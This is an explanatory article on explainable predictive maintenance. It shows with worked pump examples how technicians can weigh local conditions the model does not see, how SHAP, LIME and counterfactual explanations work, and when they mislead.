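# Explaining maintenance recommendations so that technicians can catch conditions the model does not see

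## What does a maintenance model see, and what does it miss?

Predictive maintenance schedules work on a machine by forecasting its condition from data. Sensors record data such as temperature, vibration and pressure, and the plant's work records list past failures and repairs. A statistical or machine-learning model turns these data into a recommendation, which may be a failure risk, a diagnosis or a suggested job. A person then decides whether to act on it.

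A model's inputs are the quantities it receives. The technician beside the machine may know of a local condition, which is a fact about one machine or site that no input records, such as a temporary repair, a leak or a change in the water supply. Software can show staff which inputs drove a recommendation. Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* that such explanations help people judge whether the model has already accounted for a factor or whether they must adjust for it themselves. How much they must adjust depends on which inputs the model receives.

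### From sensor readings to a recommendation

Under two older policies that need no forecast, a plant either repairs a machine after it fails or services it at fixed intervals based on statistics from many similar machines. ArcelorMittal's rolling mills in Poland used fixed intervals when Pashami and colleagues described them. Crews changed the work rolls, the cylinders that press steel strip thinner, after a set mileage or time. Each pair came out more than once a day, and reconditioning it was expensive. Estimating each roll's actual wear could let a mill run longer between changes and warn crews before a worn roll marks the steel.

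The forecast can take several forms. In a survey also titled *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024) separate anomaly detection (is something wrong?), fault diagnosis (what is causing it?) and prognosis (how long until failure?). A failure risk over a stated period, as in the pump example below, is a form of prognosis.

One case in Pashami and colleagues' paper is a system that monitors the compressed-air unit on Porto metro trains. The unit holds the suspension level and has no backup, so a failure takes the train out of service. Engineers used the fault history to choose the variables that mattered most for the common faults, then fitted two trains with eight sensors for pressure, temperature and electric current. The system also uses eight digital signals from the unit's own controller. It takes a reading every second and sends the data to a server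 every five minutes. A neural network that has learned normal operation reconstructs each new set of readings, and an alarm goes off when the reconstruction differs from the readings by more than a threshold. A fault can trigger the alarm only if it disturbs at least one of those sixteen signals.

Models that predict failures directly also need examples of past failures, and these come largely from people. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) counted a failure as confirmed when at least two of three sources supported it: operators' logs, the machine controller's fault codes, and maintenance records. Experts reviewed the ambiguous cases.

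Work records can support a forecast without any sensors. Gitzel, Subbiah and Ganz (2018), who worked at the equipment maker ABB, explain in *A Data Quality Dashboard for CMMS Data* how analysts use past failures to estimate the chance that a product still works after a given time. This estimate is useful for planning across a fleet, but it leaves out concrete events such as an overload, so Gitzel and colleagues advise scepticism about any prediction it yields for a single unit. Sensors allow predictions for individual machines, but this often costs more than people expect because the instruments must be accurate and reliable.

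### Who reads the output

Different companies send maintenance recommendations to different people. Herrmann (2026) describes two such companies in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*. In the chassis division of a German car maker, the plant operator received the warnings and decided whether they mattered. For each one, the operator had to walk to the machine and inspect it. False alarms were so common during testing that operators pooled the warnings and ranked them by urgency. At a pump manufacturer, many customers left the monitoring to the manufacturer's service team, in which electricians and mechatronic engineers work with data analysts. That team reads data from pumps at the customers' sites and often has to consult the customer before deciding what to do.

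The operator or technician at the machine can look, listen, touch the housing and remember last week's makeshift repair. A reliability engineer sees patterns across many machines and years, but mostly through records that other people wrote. A planner knows when a crew, a spare part and a production stop will be available together. People in different roles also want different things from an explanation. Pashami and colleagues expect maintenance engineers to need one that relates to the technical drawings of their installation, and managers to need one in terms of costs and savings.

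The car maker's operators doubted that a supervisor in charge of a whole series of robot stations would have the experience that comes from daily upkeep. Herrmann's account of the plant rests on company documents and four interviews, and operators have an interest in who stays involved. Their doubt is still plausible, because someone a few metres from a machine can usually see local conditions that someone in a control room can't.

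### Five ways a local condition escapes the model

Some conditions have no sensor. Experts have to establish which sensor gives early warning of which failure, work that *FailureSensorIQ* (2025) describes as labour-intensive. Even when the sensors are sensibly chosen, a fault may have to be inferred from indirect evidence. Pashami and colleagues describe a heavy vehicle with a misaligned cylinder, which a mechanic could find by opening the engine but which had to be inferred from engine temperature. In one kind of operation, the vehicle's temperatures differed clearly from those of healthy vehicles, with a gap of 0.058 on a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. In another, they were almost identical, with a gap of 0.002.

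In other cases the plant has recorded the fact, but the model never receives it. According to *Plant Memory* (2026), a typical export from a computerised maintenance management system (CMMS), where plants keep their work orders, lists the parts issued and their cost but rarely why the equipment failed. The reason may be in an optional remarks field, as in the entry "grease nahi tha, brg jam", which is a mix of Hindi and English for "there was no grease and the bearing jammed". A model that takes only the parts and cost columns misses this explanation. Data cleaning can also keep information from the model. The *Long Horizon Transformer* study dropped every stretch of data that touched a sensor gap of more than 300 seconds, and maintenance work was one of the causes of such gaps. The rule is reasonable, but it leaves less data from around the times when people were working on the machines.

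A model can also miss changes that happen after its training. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports on a model trained on a testbed's 2015 data and then run on data from 2017. It produced three to four false alarms an hour, too many for real use. Recalibrating it with the newer data did not solve the problem, which the paper takes as indirect evidence that the testbed's configuration had changed. Only retraining helped reliably. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists other causes of this problem, including new process settings, ageing equipment and different materials. It also notes that monitoring the model's error, a common safeguard, may reveal a change only after it has happened. A technician who fitted a different valve would know about that change the same day, possibly before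 the model's error rose.

A sensor can also give a wrong reading. Pashami and colleagues note that a wind turbine's sensors for blade angle, rotor speed and wind speed can fail for electrical or mechanical reasons, and that control of the turbine suffers because the controller relies on them. Suppose the angle sensor on one blade slips on its mounting. The controller will turn the blade until the sensor shows the intended angle, which leaves the blade at the wrong angle and the data looking normal. A model that takes the same signal as an input has no independent way to detect the slip, but someone who compares that blade with the other two might notice it.

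Finally, people log some work badly and some not at all. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of repair logs for hospital sterilizers that found undocumented interventions, uncertain dates and entries that recorded preventive work instead of failures. If nobody logs an overhaul, an input such as "hours since overhaul" is wrong from then on. Missing failures bias a forecast by making equipment look more reliable than it is. Gitzel and colleagues describe staff who logged one pump's failures under the building that housed it, and plants that installed their CMMS years after start-up and whose records therefore omit the early failures.

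Wind-farm records give only a rough idea of the scale of the problem. Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, used a large language model to sort 16,316 maintenance records from 280 turbines. One record describes new pads for a main brake, but its "action taken" field is empty. The procedure assigned an accepted failure mode to 71.5% of the records. Some of the remaining 28.5% had no failure to name, so the share with too little information is smaller than that. But in a check of 800 records, only 77.5% of the failure-mode results were approved, so some of the accepted labels are probably wrong.

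### A pump with a wet bearing

Suppose a cooling-water pump costs $4,000 to service now and $50,000 if it fails, and that servicing it removes the risk of failure. Servicing then saves money on average when the probability of failure is above 4,000/50,000, or 8%. (If servicing removed only half the risk, the threshold would be 16%.) The model estimates this pump's risk at 6%, so the expected loss from waiting is $3,000. The model recommends waiting because that is less than the price of the service.

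The 6% breaks down as follows:

| Component of the forecast | Failure risk |
|---|---|
| Average for the fleet | 5% |
| High vibration | +5 points |
| Low bearing temperature | −4 points |
| This pump | 6% |

The technician also knows that a gutter above this pump leaks and that the dripping water has been cooling the bearing housing. The temperature reading is correct, but the data don't show why the housing is cool. In the records used to train the model, a cool bearing usually went with low risk, but this one may be cool because it is wet. No sensor detects the drip, and if the gutter began to leak only recently, the condition is also newer than the model. The forecast is just two points below the 8% line and includes a four-point deduction for low temperature, so without that deduction it would be above the line.

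### The input list and the factor display

The plant could show this technician an input list or a factor display, which are easy to confuse. An input list names everything the model takes into account, which for the pump might be vibration, bearing temperature, motor current and hours since overhaul. The list is the same for every forecast, so the plant could print it once. A factor display shows the few inputs that most affected this recommendation, with the direction and size of each effect. The two middle rows of the table are a factor display. The number beside each input is its attribution, the share of the prediction that an explanation method assigns to it, and it can change from one forecast to the next.

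Pashami and colleagues point out that a forecast of remaining life may be too optimistic because the model leaves out some factor, and that experts can correct for this only if they know which factors it includes. This is the argument for an input list. The factor display is what Cummins and colleagues call a local explanation, which covers a single data point, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves for any data point. An input list gives less information than a global explanation because it names the inputs but doesn't show how the model uses them.

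Methods that rank inputs by importance are by far the most popular kind of explanation, but Pashami and colleagues complain that they meet none of the needs of maintenance decisions, because they do little to establish how serious a fault is or to plan a complicated repair. That seems fair for those tasks. The explanation can do less in the pump example, because the technician first has to decide whether 6% is believable and can assess the fault's severity and plan the repair later.

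The pump's factor display leaves out hours since overhaul, which is on the input list, because it hardly changed this forecast. A technician who mistakes the display for a complete list of inputs might think the model ignored the last overhaul, and then adjust the 6% for something it already includes. The input list prevents that mistake, but it doesn't show that bearing temperature lowered today's risk estimate by four points.

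## How can a list of factors reveal something that is not on it?

A list can point to something missing in two ways. If the list is complete, a reader who doesn't find a fact on it learns that the model does not receive that fact. An entry can also remind the reader of what might explain it, as "low bearing temperature" may remind the technician of the leaking gutter. Either way, the technician must already know about the gutter or the water, and must then work out what it implies for the forecast. That reasoning is different in each of three versions of the pump example, although all three have the same 6% forecast, the same factor display, and the same 8% threshold above which servicing is worthwhile.

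### Three pumps with the same forecast

The technician at the wet pump knows that water from the leaking gutter may be cooling the bearing. If the water accounts for all of the cooling, the temperature reading is no longer reassuring, and the technician can remove the four-point deduction for it. The risk of failure is then 10%, which is the fleet's 5% plus five points for vibration. At that risk, waiting has an expected cost of $5,000, more than the $4,000 service.

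This assumes that the points simply add up and that a dry bearing would have run at an ordinary temperature. But the forecast passes 8% if more than two of the four points are removed, so the technician only has to judge that the drip caused most of the deduction, not all of it. The technician can also test this by covering the housing, letting the temperature settle and reading it again. If the bearing still runs cool, the 6% looks sound, but if it runs hot, the risk is probably above 10%.

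The gritty pump has no leak. Contractors have been working on the water main upstream, and the technician has just emptied sand out of the strainer. Neither row of the factor display relates to the sand or the work on the main, and none of the four entries on the input list concerns the water. So the grit cannot affect the forecast until it has done enough damage to change the vibration or the current.

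Suppose grit doubles the odds of failure. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 6% risk means odds of 6/94, or 0.064. Doubling gives 0.128, which converts back to a risk of 0.128/1.128, or about 11%. That is above the 8% at which servicing becomes worthwhile, so the pump should be serviced. The doubling is only a guess, but servicing is worthwhile if grit raises the odds by more than about 36%, because an 8% risk corresponds to odds of 0.087, which is 1.36 times the starting odds.

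The third pump has no leak or grit, but the technician listens to it and hears the bearing running rough. Raising the 6% because of this noise is a natural mistake called double counting. High vibration has already added five points, and the ear and the sensor are detecting the same motion. A technician who adds another five points arrives at 11% and orders a $4,000 service to avoid an expected loss of $3,000.

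A formula for updating odds shows where the mistake lies:

new odds = old odds × (share of failing pumps with the observation ÷ share of surviving pumps with the observation)

Both shares must come from pumps with the same inputs as this one. Suppose that across the whole fleet, technicians hear roughness in 80% of the pumps that go on to fail and in 20% of those that don't. The ratio is 4, which would raise the risk from 6% to about 20%. But among pumps whose sensors already show high vibration, technicians might hear roughness in 90% of those that fail and 85% of those that don't. That ratio is 1.06, which would raise the risk from 6% to 6.3%.

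Overlap of this kind is common in prediction problems. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) point out in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, a chapter comparing formulas with expert judgment, that predictors often reflect the same unobserved causes. For example, a student's test scores and grades both depend on ability and motivation. Similarly, a worn bearing tends to make noise, vibrate and heat up, so a technician who notices one of these symptoms often learns little that the sensors have not already recorded. But the overlap can be partial. If the sensor is at the motor end and the roughness comes from the pump end, part of what the technician hears is new information.

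### What the technician has to work out

The technician therefore has to work out whether the model's inputs already capture an observation, directly or by proxy, whether the observation raises or lowers the risk, and by how much. A proxy is an input that partly reflects the effect of something the model does not measure. For example, vibration would partly reflect the effect of grit once the grit had worn the pump.

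All three questions concern the ratio in the formula. If the inputs already carry everything the observation could tell, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay where it is. A ratio above 1 pushes the risk up and a ratio below 1 pushes it down. The further it is from 1, the bigger the change. The input list and the factor display each supply only part of this:

| Question | Input list | Factor display |
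|---|---|---|
| Is the observation already in the inputs? | Shows whether the model receives that quantity. The reader has to think of possible proxies. | Points to a possible proxy if that input moved this forecast. |
| Which way does it push the risk? | No answer | An answer only if the observation explains a displayed factor, as the drip does. |
| How far does it push the risk? | No answer | A rough figure in the same situation, and otherwise no answer. |

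The display gives the technician most of what they need to account for the drip. It shows that the reading lowered the risk by four points, so correcting that deduction raises the risk, by about four points if the reading has no value.

The input list shows whether the model receives any measurement of water quality, but neither document has any more information about grit. Technicians have to learn from experience, the manufacturer or the plant's own records that grit damages pumps, and roughly how much.

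In the rough bearing example, high vibration is a useful proxy only if it reflects the bearing's condition. Pashami and colleagues note that different faults can have similar symptoms, and that people who mistake one for another often replace a healthy component and fail to prevent the breakdown. Suppose the high vibration comes from a loose mounting bolt and the roughness from a damaged bearing. The "high vibration" row then appears to cover what the technician heard, but it mostly reflects the loose bolt. The technician cannot tell this from the display, but might find out by tightening the bolt and listening again.

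### Why a missing factor is ambiguous

The pump's factor display omits motor current and hours since overhaul because they made little difference to this forecast. It omits water quality because the model never receives it. A technician who has only the display cannot tell which of the missing factors the model received. Their knowledge of the water may justify changing the forecast, but adjusting for motor current would count it twice because the forecast already accounts for it.

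Many readers may not notice that anything is missing. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people evaluate a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into categories. They varied the structure of a tree of reasons a car might not start, and found that people were "quite insensitive" to what it left out. A fault tree is supposed to cover the whole problem, whereas a factor display is short on purpose, so the finding doesn't transfer exactly. Still, if people overlook gaps in a diagram that ought to be complete, they are unlikely to think of the water when they read a two-row display.

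It should be easier to start with an observation and check whether the list covers it. The technician with sand in the strainer can look through four entries for anything about water in a few seconds. This works only if the list is complete and its names make sense to the reader, who must also have noticed the sand already and think it might matter.

In the same experiments, people judged one branch of the tree to be more important when the researchers presented it as two separate branches. A display that gives vibration and motor current a row each could similarly lead a technician to count a single worn bearing twice when it causes both readings. The sound of the bearing would then feel like a third piece of evidence.

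### The broken leg

The drip and the grit raise an old question about when a person should overrule a formula, which the psychologist Paul Meehl set out in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In Meehl's example, a sociologist's equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible sociologist would stick to the 90%. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the sociologist's sample. He can still use the news with confidence, without statistics on fractures and cinema visits, because a broken leg is one of many injuries that keep people from moving about, and going to the cinema requires moving about.

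Meehl generally favoured formulas over experts and allowed only a narrow exception. The broken leg is easy to verify, it is certainly not in the equation, and it reduces the probability almost to zero by a mechanism that everyone understands. The drip comes fairly close, because the technician can see the water and everyone knows that water cools metal, although it is less certain how much of the four points it explains. The grit is a weaker case because its effect could be large or small. The rough bearing does not qualify as an exception if the vibration sensor has already registered it.

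Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust later replied to people who relied too freely on this exception. Their 1989 article in *Science*, *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, accepts that someone who spots the rare fact can beat the formula. But in the few studies where experts saw the formula's conclusion and could override it, they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted it. They found too many exceptions, and more of their changes were wrong than right. The article leaves open whether people who overrode the formula more sparingly would gain an advantage, since nobody had tested that adequately.

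The 1993 chapter describes two of these studies. Lewis Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in the results of a personality test, and their judgments were less valid than the rule alone. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen then ran a similar test with baseball's Most Valuable Player award. They told people, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Following this rule every time would have produced 14 correct judgments. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who didn't both averaged fewer than 14. The knowledgeable group did worse, even though its members were more likely to remember who had won. They reported using the rule less often.

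### Why people find too many exceptions

Almost every case has something special about it, which is part of the trouble. Dawes once tested this on his colleagues who chose graduate students for the psychology department at the University of Oregon. He told them he was screening out applicants below a certain score, but secretly sent them any low scorer who seemed to have a strength that grades and test scores did not reflect. The committee didn't notice and rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission, because for each of them there was a higher scorer with a comparable strength.

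A pump can be misjudged in the same way. A technician who finds grit in one strainer may not know how many of the pumps in the training records also ran on gritty water. If hardly any did, the 6% applies to a pump with clean water, and doubling the odds gives 11%, as before. If half of them did, the 6% is already an average over both kinds. The same doubling then puts the clean pumps at about 4.1% and the gritty ones at about 7.9%, just below the 8% line. A broken leg has to be rare as well as absent from the formula, and an input list shows only whether it is absent.

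The reply is weaker, though, when the person has information the formula lacks. Dawes and colleagues sort comparisons between experts and formulas by the information each side had. The two sides may have the same information, entirely different information, or some information in common and some of their own, or one side may have everything the other has and more. The formula's advantage was uniform when both sides had the same information, and in those cases the expert had no extra fact that could reveal an exception.

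Extra information did not always help the experts either. Pennsylvania's parole interviewers met the prisoners and could see their records. Over a one-year follow-up, the strongest correlation between any of their ratings and any outcome was 0.06. A formula that used only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22, which is still weak. The exceptions came mainly from medicine. In one study, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for critical illness. Dawes and colleagues suspect that doctors in such studies noticed valid signs at the bedside that the scoring systems did not include. They add that a later version, APACHE-III, beat such judgments at predicting who would survive to leave hospital.

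A technician and a maintenance model share some information, but each also has information the other lacks. The model receives more readings than anyone could follow, while the technician can see a gutter leaking over a temperature sensor. Dawes and colleagues found only one study that seemed to compare people and models in this situation, on the causes of chest pain, and they considered such comparisons particularly hard to interpret. Their evidence is a good reason to distrust a vague feeling that this pump is different, but it is much less relevant to a visible leak. Later experiments are a better guide to such cases because they deliberately gave people private information, meaning facts with predictive value that the model does not use.

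The 1989 reply counts right and wrong changes equally, but in a maintenance plant their costs differ greatly. Suppose the model recommends waiting on twelve pumps, a technician services them anyway, and only one would have failed. The twelve services cost $48,000 and prevent a $50,000 failure, so the plant comes out $2,000 ahead even though eleven of them were unnecessary. Skipping a service that the model recommends saves $4,000 each time, but this pays only if more than 92% of those pumps keep running. A plant with these costs can therefore afford many unnecessary services, if its crews have the time, but very few wrongly skipped ones.

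Dawes and colleagues would rather add the extra fact to the model than leave each person to adjust for it. Experts can name the variables they think are missing, including subjective ratings, and analysts can check whether those variables predict anything. If someone suspects that conditions changed on a particular date, analysts can mark cases as before or after it and test whether the best formula changed too. This would suit the gritty water if the works go on for months and affect many pumps. It would help little with a gutter that began to drip on one pump last week, because there are no past cases to learn from and the decision is due now.

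## How are the factors calculated, and when do they mislead?

The wet pump's factor display shows +5 points for vibration and −4 for bearing temperature. These numbers depend on both the pump and how the software divides the forecast among the factors. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, was by far the most common method of doing this in the 102 maintenance papers that Cummins and colleagues surveyed. SHAP adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

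### The Shapley calculation for the pump

The software needs the model's forecast for every combination of known readings. Motor current and hours since overhaul hardly affected this forecast, so two inputs are enough here:

| Readings the model has | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Vibration only | 11% |
| Temperature only | 2% |
| Both | 6% |

The calculation adds the readings one at a time. If vibration comes first, it raises the forecast from 5% to 11% (+6), and temperature then lowers it to 6% (−5). If temperature comes first, it lowers the forecast from 5% to 2% (−3), and vibration then raises it to 6% (+4). Neither order is more correct, so Shapley's rule averages each reading's two changes. Vibration gets (6 + 4)/2 = +5, and temperature gets (−5 − 3)/2 = −4. The two attributions add up to +1, the difference between the fleet's 5% and this pump's 6%.

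The same procedure works for any number of inputs. Cassandro and Groth (2026), in *Explainable AI for Maintenance Decision Support of Cryogenic Hydrogen Pumps*, used it on the pumps of a hydrogen fuelling station and give the general formula:

attribution of input j = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (q − |S| − 1)! / q! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here q is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that doesn't include j, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With two inputs, this share is always one half.

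The number of sets doubles with each extra input. Two inputs have four sets, all four of the pump's inputs have sixteen, and twenty inputs have more than a million. Software therefore has to estimate the average from a sample or use a shortcut. Cassandro and Groth's station recorded 95 variables, but their models were made of decision trees, which have an exact shortcut.

Attributions are in the units of the model's output, which need not be percentage points of risk. Cassandro and Groth trained a separate model for each of three failure modes. They found much smaller attributions for the pump not starting when required than for the other two failure modes, and took this as a sign of more diffuse wear. But the model for that failure mode averages probabilities across its trees, while the other two add up scores and convert them to probabilities afterwards, so the attributions may differ only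 because they are on different scales. A technician who compares displays from two models could make the same mistake.

### Why deleting a factor differs from rerunning the model

The table shows that the model forecasts 11% from the vibration reading alone. The technician who knows that the bearing is wet would get 10% instead by deleting the −4. A cool bearing lowers the forecast by three points on its own, but by five points when the model also has the high vibration reading. The extra two points come from the combination of the two readings, and Shapley's rule splits them equally between the readings. Deleting the −4 therefore removes only half of this joint effect, whereas rerunning the model without the temperature removes all of it.

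Both answers are above the 8% line, so the pump needs servicing either way. If the service cost $5,250 instead of $4,000, the line would be at 10.5%, and the two answers would lead to opposite decisions. The technician should then go by the rerun, because it gives the model's forecast without a trustworthy temperature reading.

Most models need a number for every input, so the software can't leave the temperature blank when it reruns the model. It usually fills the gap with temperatures from other pumps, runs the model for each one and averages the results. The answer therefore depends on the choice of pumps.

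### Surrogates, rules and counterfactuals

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In the pump's formula, risk might rise by two points for each extra millimetre per second of vibration. LIME therefore describes how the prediction changes around today's readings, whereas SHAP explains how far the prediction is from the average prediction.

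*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) compared LIME and SHAP with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a normal case to the abnormal one. One test used office ventilation units that report twelve quantities each. Expert technicians chose the quantities that explained a sensor fault, and Sipple and Youssef measured how far each method's attributions were from that choice in 406 abnormal observations. Across their tests, Integrated Gradients had significantly lower errors than the alternatives. However, Integrated Gradients was the basis of the method they were proposing, and the technicians chose what would help with a diagnosis, which isn't necessarily what the model relied on.

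An explanation can also be an if-then rule. *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) adds such rules to the alarm system for Porto's metro compressors. The software takes the same data as the neural network and learns rules that predict the network's reconstruction error, which sets off the alarm. For one air leak, the rule predicted an error of 1.52 if a reading linked to valve H1 exceeded 1.5. This pointed the workshop to a single valve, while the SHAP chart for the same alarm listed many inputs.

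According to Gama and colleagues, the rules identified the correct cause in all three failures they studied. The rules were much worse at reproducing the alarms. The network's error was 2.82 in the valve example and 3.83 and 2.74 in the other two, but the rules predicted between 1.5 and 1.7 each time. The paper's alarm threshold is 2.57, so none of these predictions would have set off an alarm. A short rule can help a technician find the cause even if it reproduces the model's output poorly, but the technician shouldn't take its cut-off of 1.5 as the point where the alarm starts.

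A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would change the output, such as "the model would recommend servicing if vibration rose above 7 mm/s". In *Counterfactual explanations for remaining useful life estimation within a Bayesian framework*, Andringa, Baptista and Santos (2025) generated counterfactuals for simulated jet engines. Their software altered the readings of 14 sensors over 30 flights until the forecast of remaining life rose or fell by ten flights. They suggest that engineers can use the results to judge a repair in advance. For example, if washing an engine lowers its temperature by a certain amount, the counterfactual would show how many flights the wash adds.

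A counterfactual that recommends lowering the temperature is useful only if doing so protects the engine. Andringa and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a machine that runs hot because it is poorly lubricated. The temperature is only a symptom, and an expert would know to fix the lubrication. In the case of the wet pump, the leaking gutter has cooled the bearing, as a counterfactual might recommend, and the forecast has fallen even though the pump's condition has not improved.

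### The same forecast can have different factors

Suppose the plant fits a second vibration sensor that duplicates the first. Either sensor gives the model the same information as both, so the forecasts in the table stay the same. But there are now three inputs and six possible orders, and the averages come to about +2.7 for each vibration sensor and −4.3 for temperature. Low temperature therefore replaces vibration as the biggest factor on the display, even though the pump hasn't changed. Cassandro and Groth add up the attributions of inputs from the same part of the machine, which would give the two sensors a combined +5.3.

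Related sensors also make it harder to fill in a missing reading. If the software draws temperatures at random from the whole fleet, it may give a pump under full load the temperature of a pump on standby. The model was not trained on such combinations, so its output may be meaningless. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025) reports this problem at a chip factory, where the standard Shapley method relied on unrealistic routes through the production process.

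Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, fill the gap with readings from normal periods when the other sensors looked similar. They report that this identified the sensors behind a disturbance more accurately, including on data from a water-treatment plant with 51 sensors. If the same idea is used in Shapley's calculation, however, a sensor the model ignores can receive an attribution. For example, if the model ignores motor current but the current rises and falls with vibration, knowing the current alone would still change the expected forecast, so the current would receive an attribution and could appear on the display.

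The comparison baseline matters just as much. The pump's +5 and −4 are relative to the fleet's average forecast of 5%. Compared with pumps that vibrate as much as this one, whose average forecast is 11%, vibration contributes 0 and temperature contributes −5. Both sets of numbers are correct. The first helps explain why this pump is riskier than most, and the second shows how much the cool bearing matters. Sipple and Youssef give an example in which switching between two equally valid baselines moves the entire attribution from one input to the other. This can easily happen with equipment that has separate heating and cooling modes, because normal readings differ between them.

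Sometimes the software explains the wrong quantity. Suppose a model predicts that a motor should draw 40 amps under its present load, and an alarm goes off because the motor draws 50. As *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (2022) points out, LIME and SHAP explain the predicted value. Their factors would explain why 40 amps is normal for this load, but not why the motor draws 10 amps more.

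Methods that rely on random samples can also give slightly different attributions each time they run on the same case, as *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) notes. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that a confident prediction does not guarantee a consistent explanation. It cites earlier work in which SHAP became more stable but needed more computing when the comparison sample grew from 100 cases to 1,000.

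Different attribution methods often disagree about the same model, and practitioners have no reliable way to choose between them, according to research reviewed in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026). In the paper's own experiments, SHAP gave different attributions for different kinds of model even when their predictions agreed. If a plant replaces its model, the factors could therefore change even though the recommendations stay the same.

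### Does the explanation match the model?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. One test is to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanations alone. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) applied this test to four methods on real datasets and found that the predictions rebuilt from SHAP explanations were closest to the original model's, while those from LIME were furthest away.

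A more common test deletes the inputs with the largest attributions and checks how much the forecast changes. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on neural networks that forecast the remaining life of simulated jet engines, up to 125 flights. They tried Integrated Gradients, occlusion and attention. Occlusion blanks out small patches of data and records how the forecast changes, much like rerunning the pump model without its temperature reading. Attention uses the weights that one type of network assigns to different moments in time.

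| Method | Change in forecast after deleting the top 20% of the data | Agreement after adding sensor noise | Agreement after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 36 flights | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35 flights | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 13 flights | 0.98 | not tested |

The agreement columns compare rankings, where 1 means the order is identical. Small sensor errors hardly affected any of the methods. Retraining the network from a different random start, with the same design and data, changed the rankings considerably. This is the more worrying result for a plant that retrains its model every few months, because staff could see different leading factors for a machine that hasn't changed.

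Nguyen and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients or occlusion and advise against using attention to identify a sensor. Their advice about attention is well founded, since their attention scores distinguish between moments in time but not between sensors. The other two methods are harder to judge. The study did not delete data at random for comparison, so some of the 36 flights may reflect damage that any deletion would cause. It also left out SHAP because of the computing time.

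Deletion tests don't compare an explanation with a known correct answer, so *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) also used artificial data in which the researchers knew exactly which readings mattered. The paper's own method did best, but its overlap with the correct readings averaged only about 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. According to the paper itself, the artificial data may also have favoured its method.

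Real machines rarely come with a known correct explanation to check the factors against. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) notes that an attribution map for vibration data has no reference value, so experts usually inspect it by eye for physical plausibility. Inspection can catch an absurd explanation, but it is less useful against a wrong one that looks sensible, which is more dangerous for a technician.

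### When the display points to the wrong culprit

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still mislead, because the model may have learned from a proxy. Suppose a company has records for 1,000 pumps. Grit in the water causes failures, but nobody measures it. The pumps on gritty water also tend to draw more motor current because they lift the water higher, though the extra current does them no harm. The model's only input is motor current, which can therefore act as a proxy for grit.

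| | High current | Normal current |
|---|---|---|
| Gritty water | 200 pumps, 20 failed (10%) | 50 pumps, 5 failed (10%) |
| Clean water | 50 pumps, 1 failed (2%) | 700 pumps, 14 failed (2%) |
| Model's forecast | 21 of 250, or 8.4% | 19 of 750, or 2.5% |

In each row, the failure rate is the same whatever the current. But the model can't distinguish the rows, so it learns to predict high risk from high current. The average failure rate across all the pumps is 4%, so the display for a pump with high current shows one factor, "high motor current, +4.4 points". This describes the model accurately, and because the model has only one input, there is no doubt about how to divide the points.

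A technician who trusts the display might adjust the pump until it draws a normal current. The forecast would drop from 8.4% to 2.5%, and the recommendation would change from servicing to waiting. But if the pump is pumping gritty water, its risk would still be 10%. Gama and colleagues describe a milder case on the railways. A train came in because of an alarm in its compressed-air unit, the workshop replaced the wrong part, and the train was back a few hours later with the same problem.

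The forecast is also wrong for pumps that don't fit the usual pattern. A pump with high current on clean water has a 2% risk, but the model recommends a $4,000 service to avoid an expected loss of $1,000. A pump with normal current on gritty water has a 10% risk, but the model recommends waiting. A technician who knows the water supply can correct both recommendations.

Correcting the forecast is harder when a pump has both grit and high current. Water isn't on the input list, and the list can't show which unlisted conditions the inputs partly reflect, so the technician may assume that the 8.4% forecast doesn't account for water. In these records, grit multiplies the odds of failure by about 5.4, and applying that to 8.4% gives a risk of 33%. The true figure is 10%, because the forecast already includes most of the effect of grit through the current.

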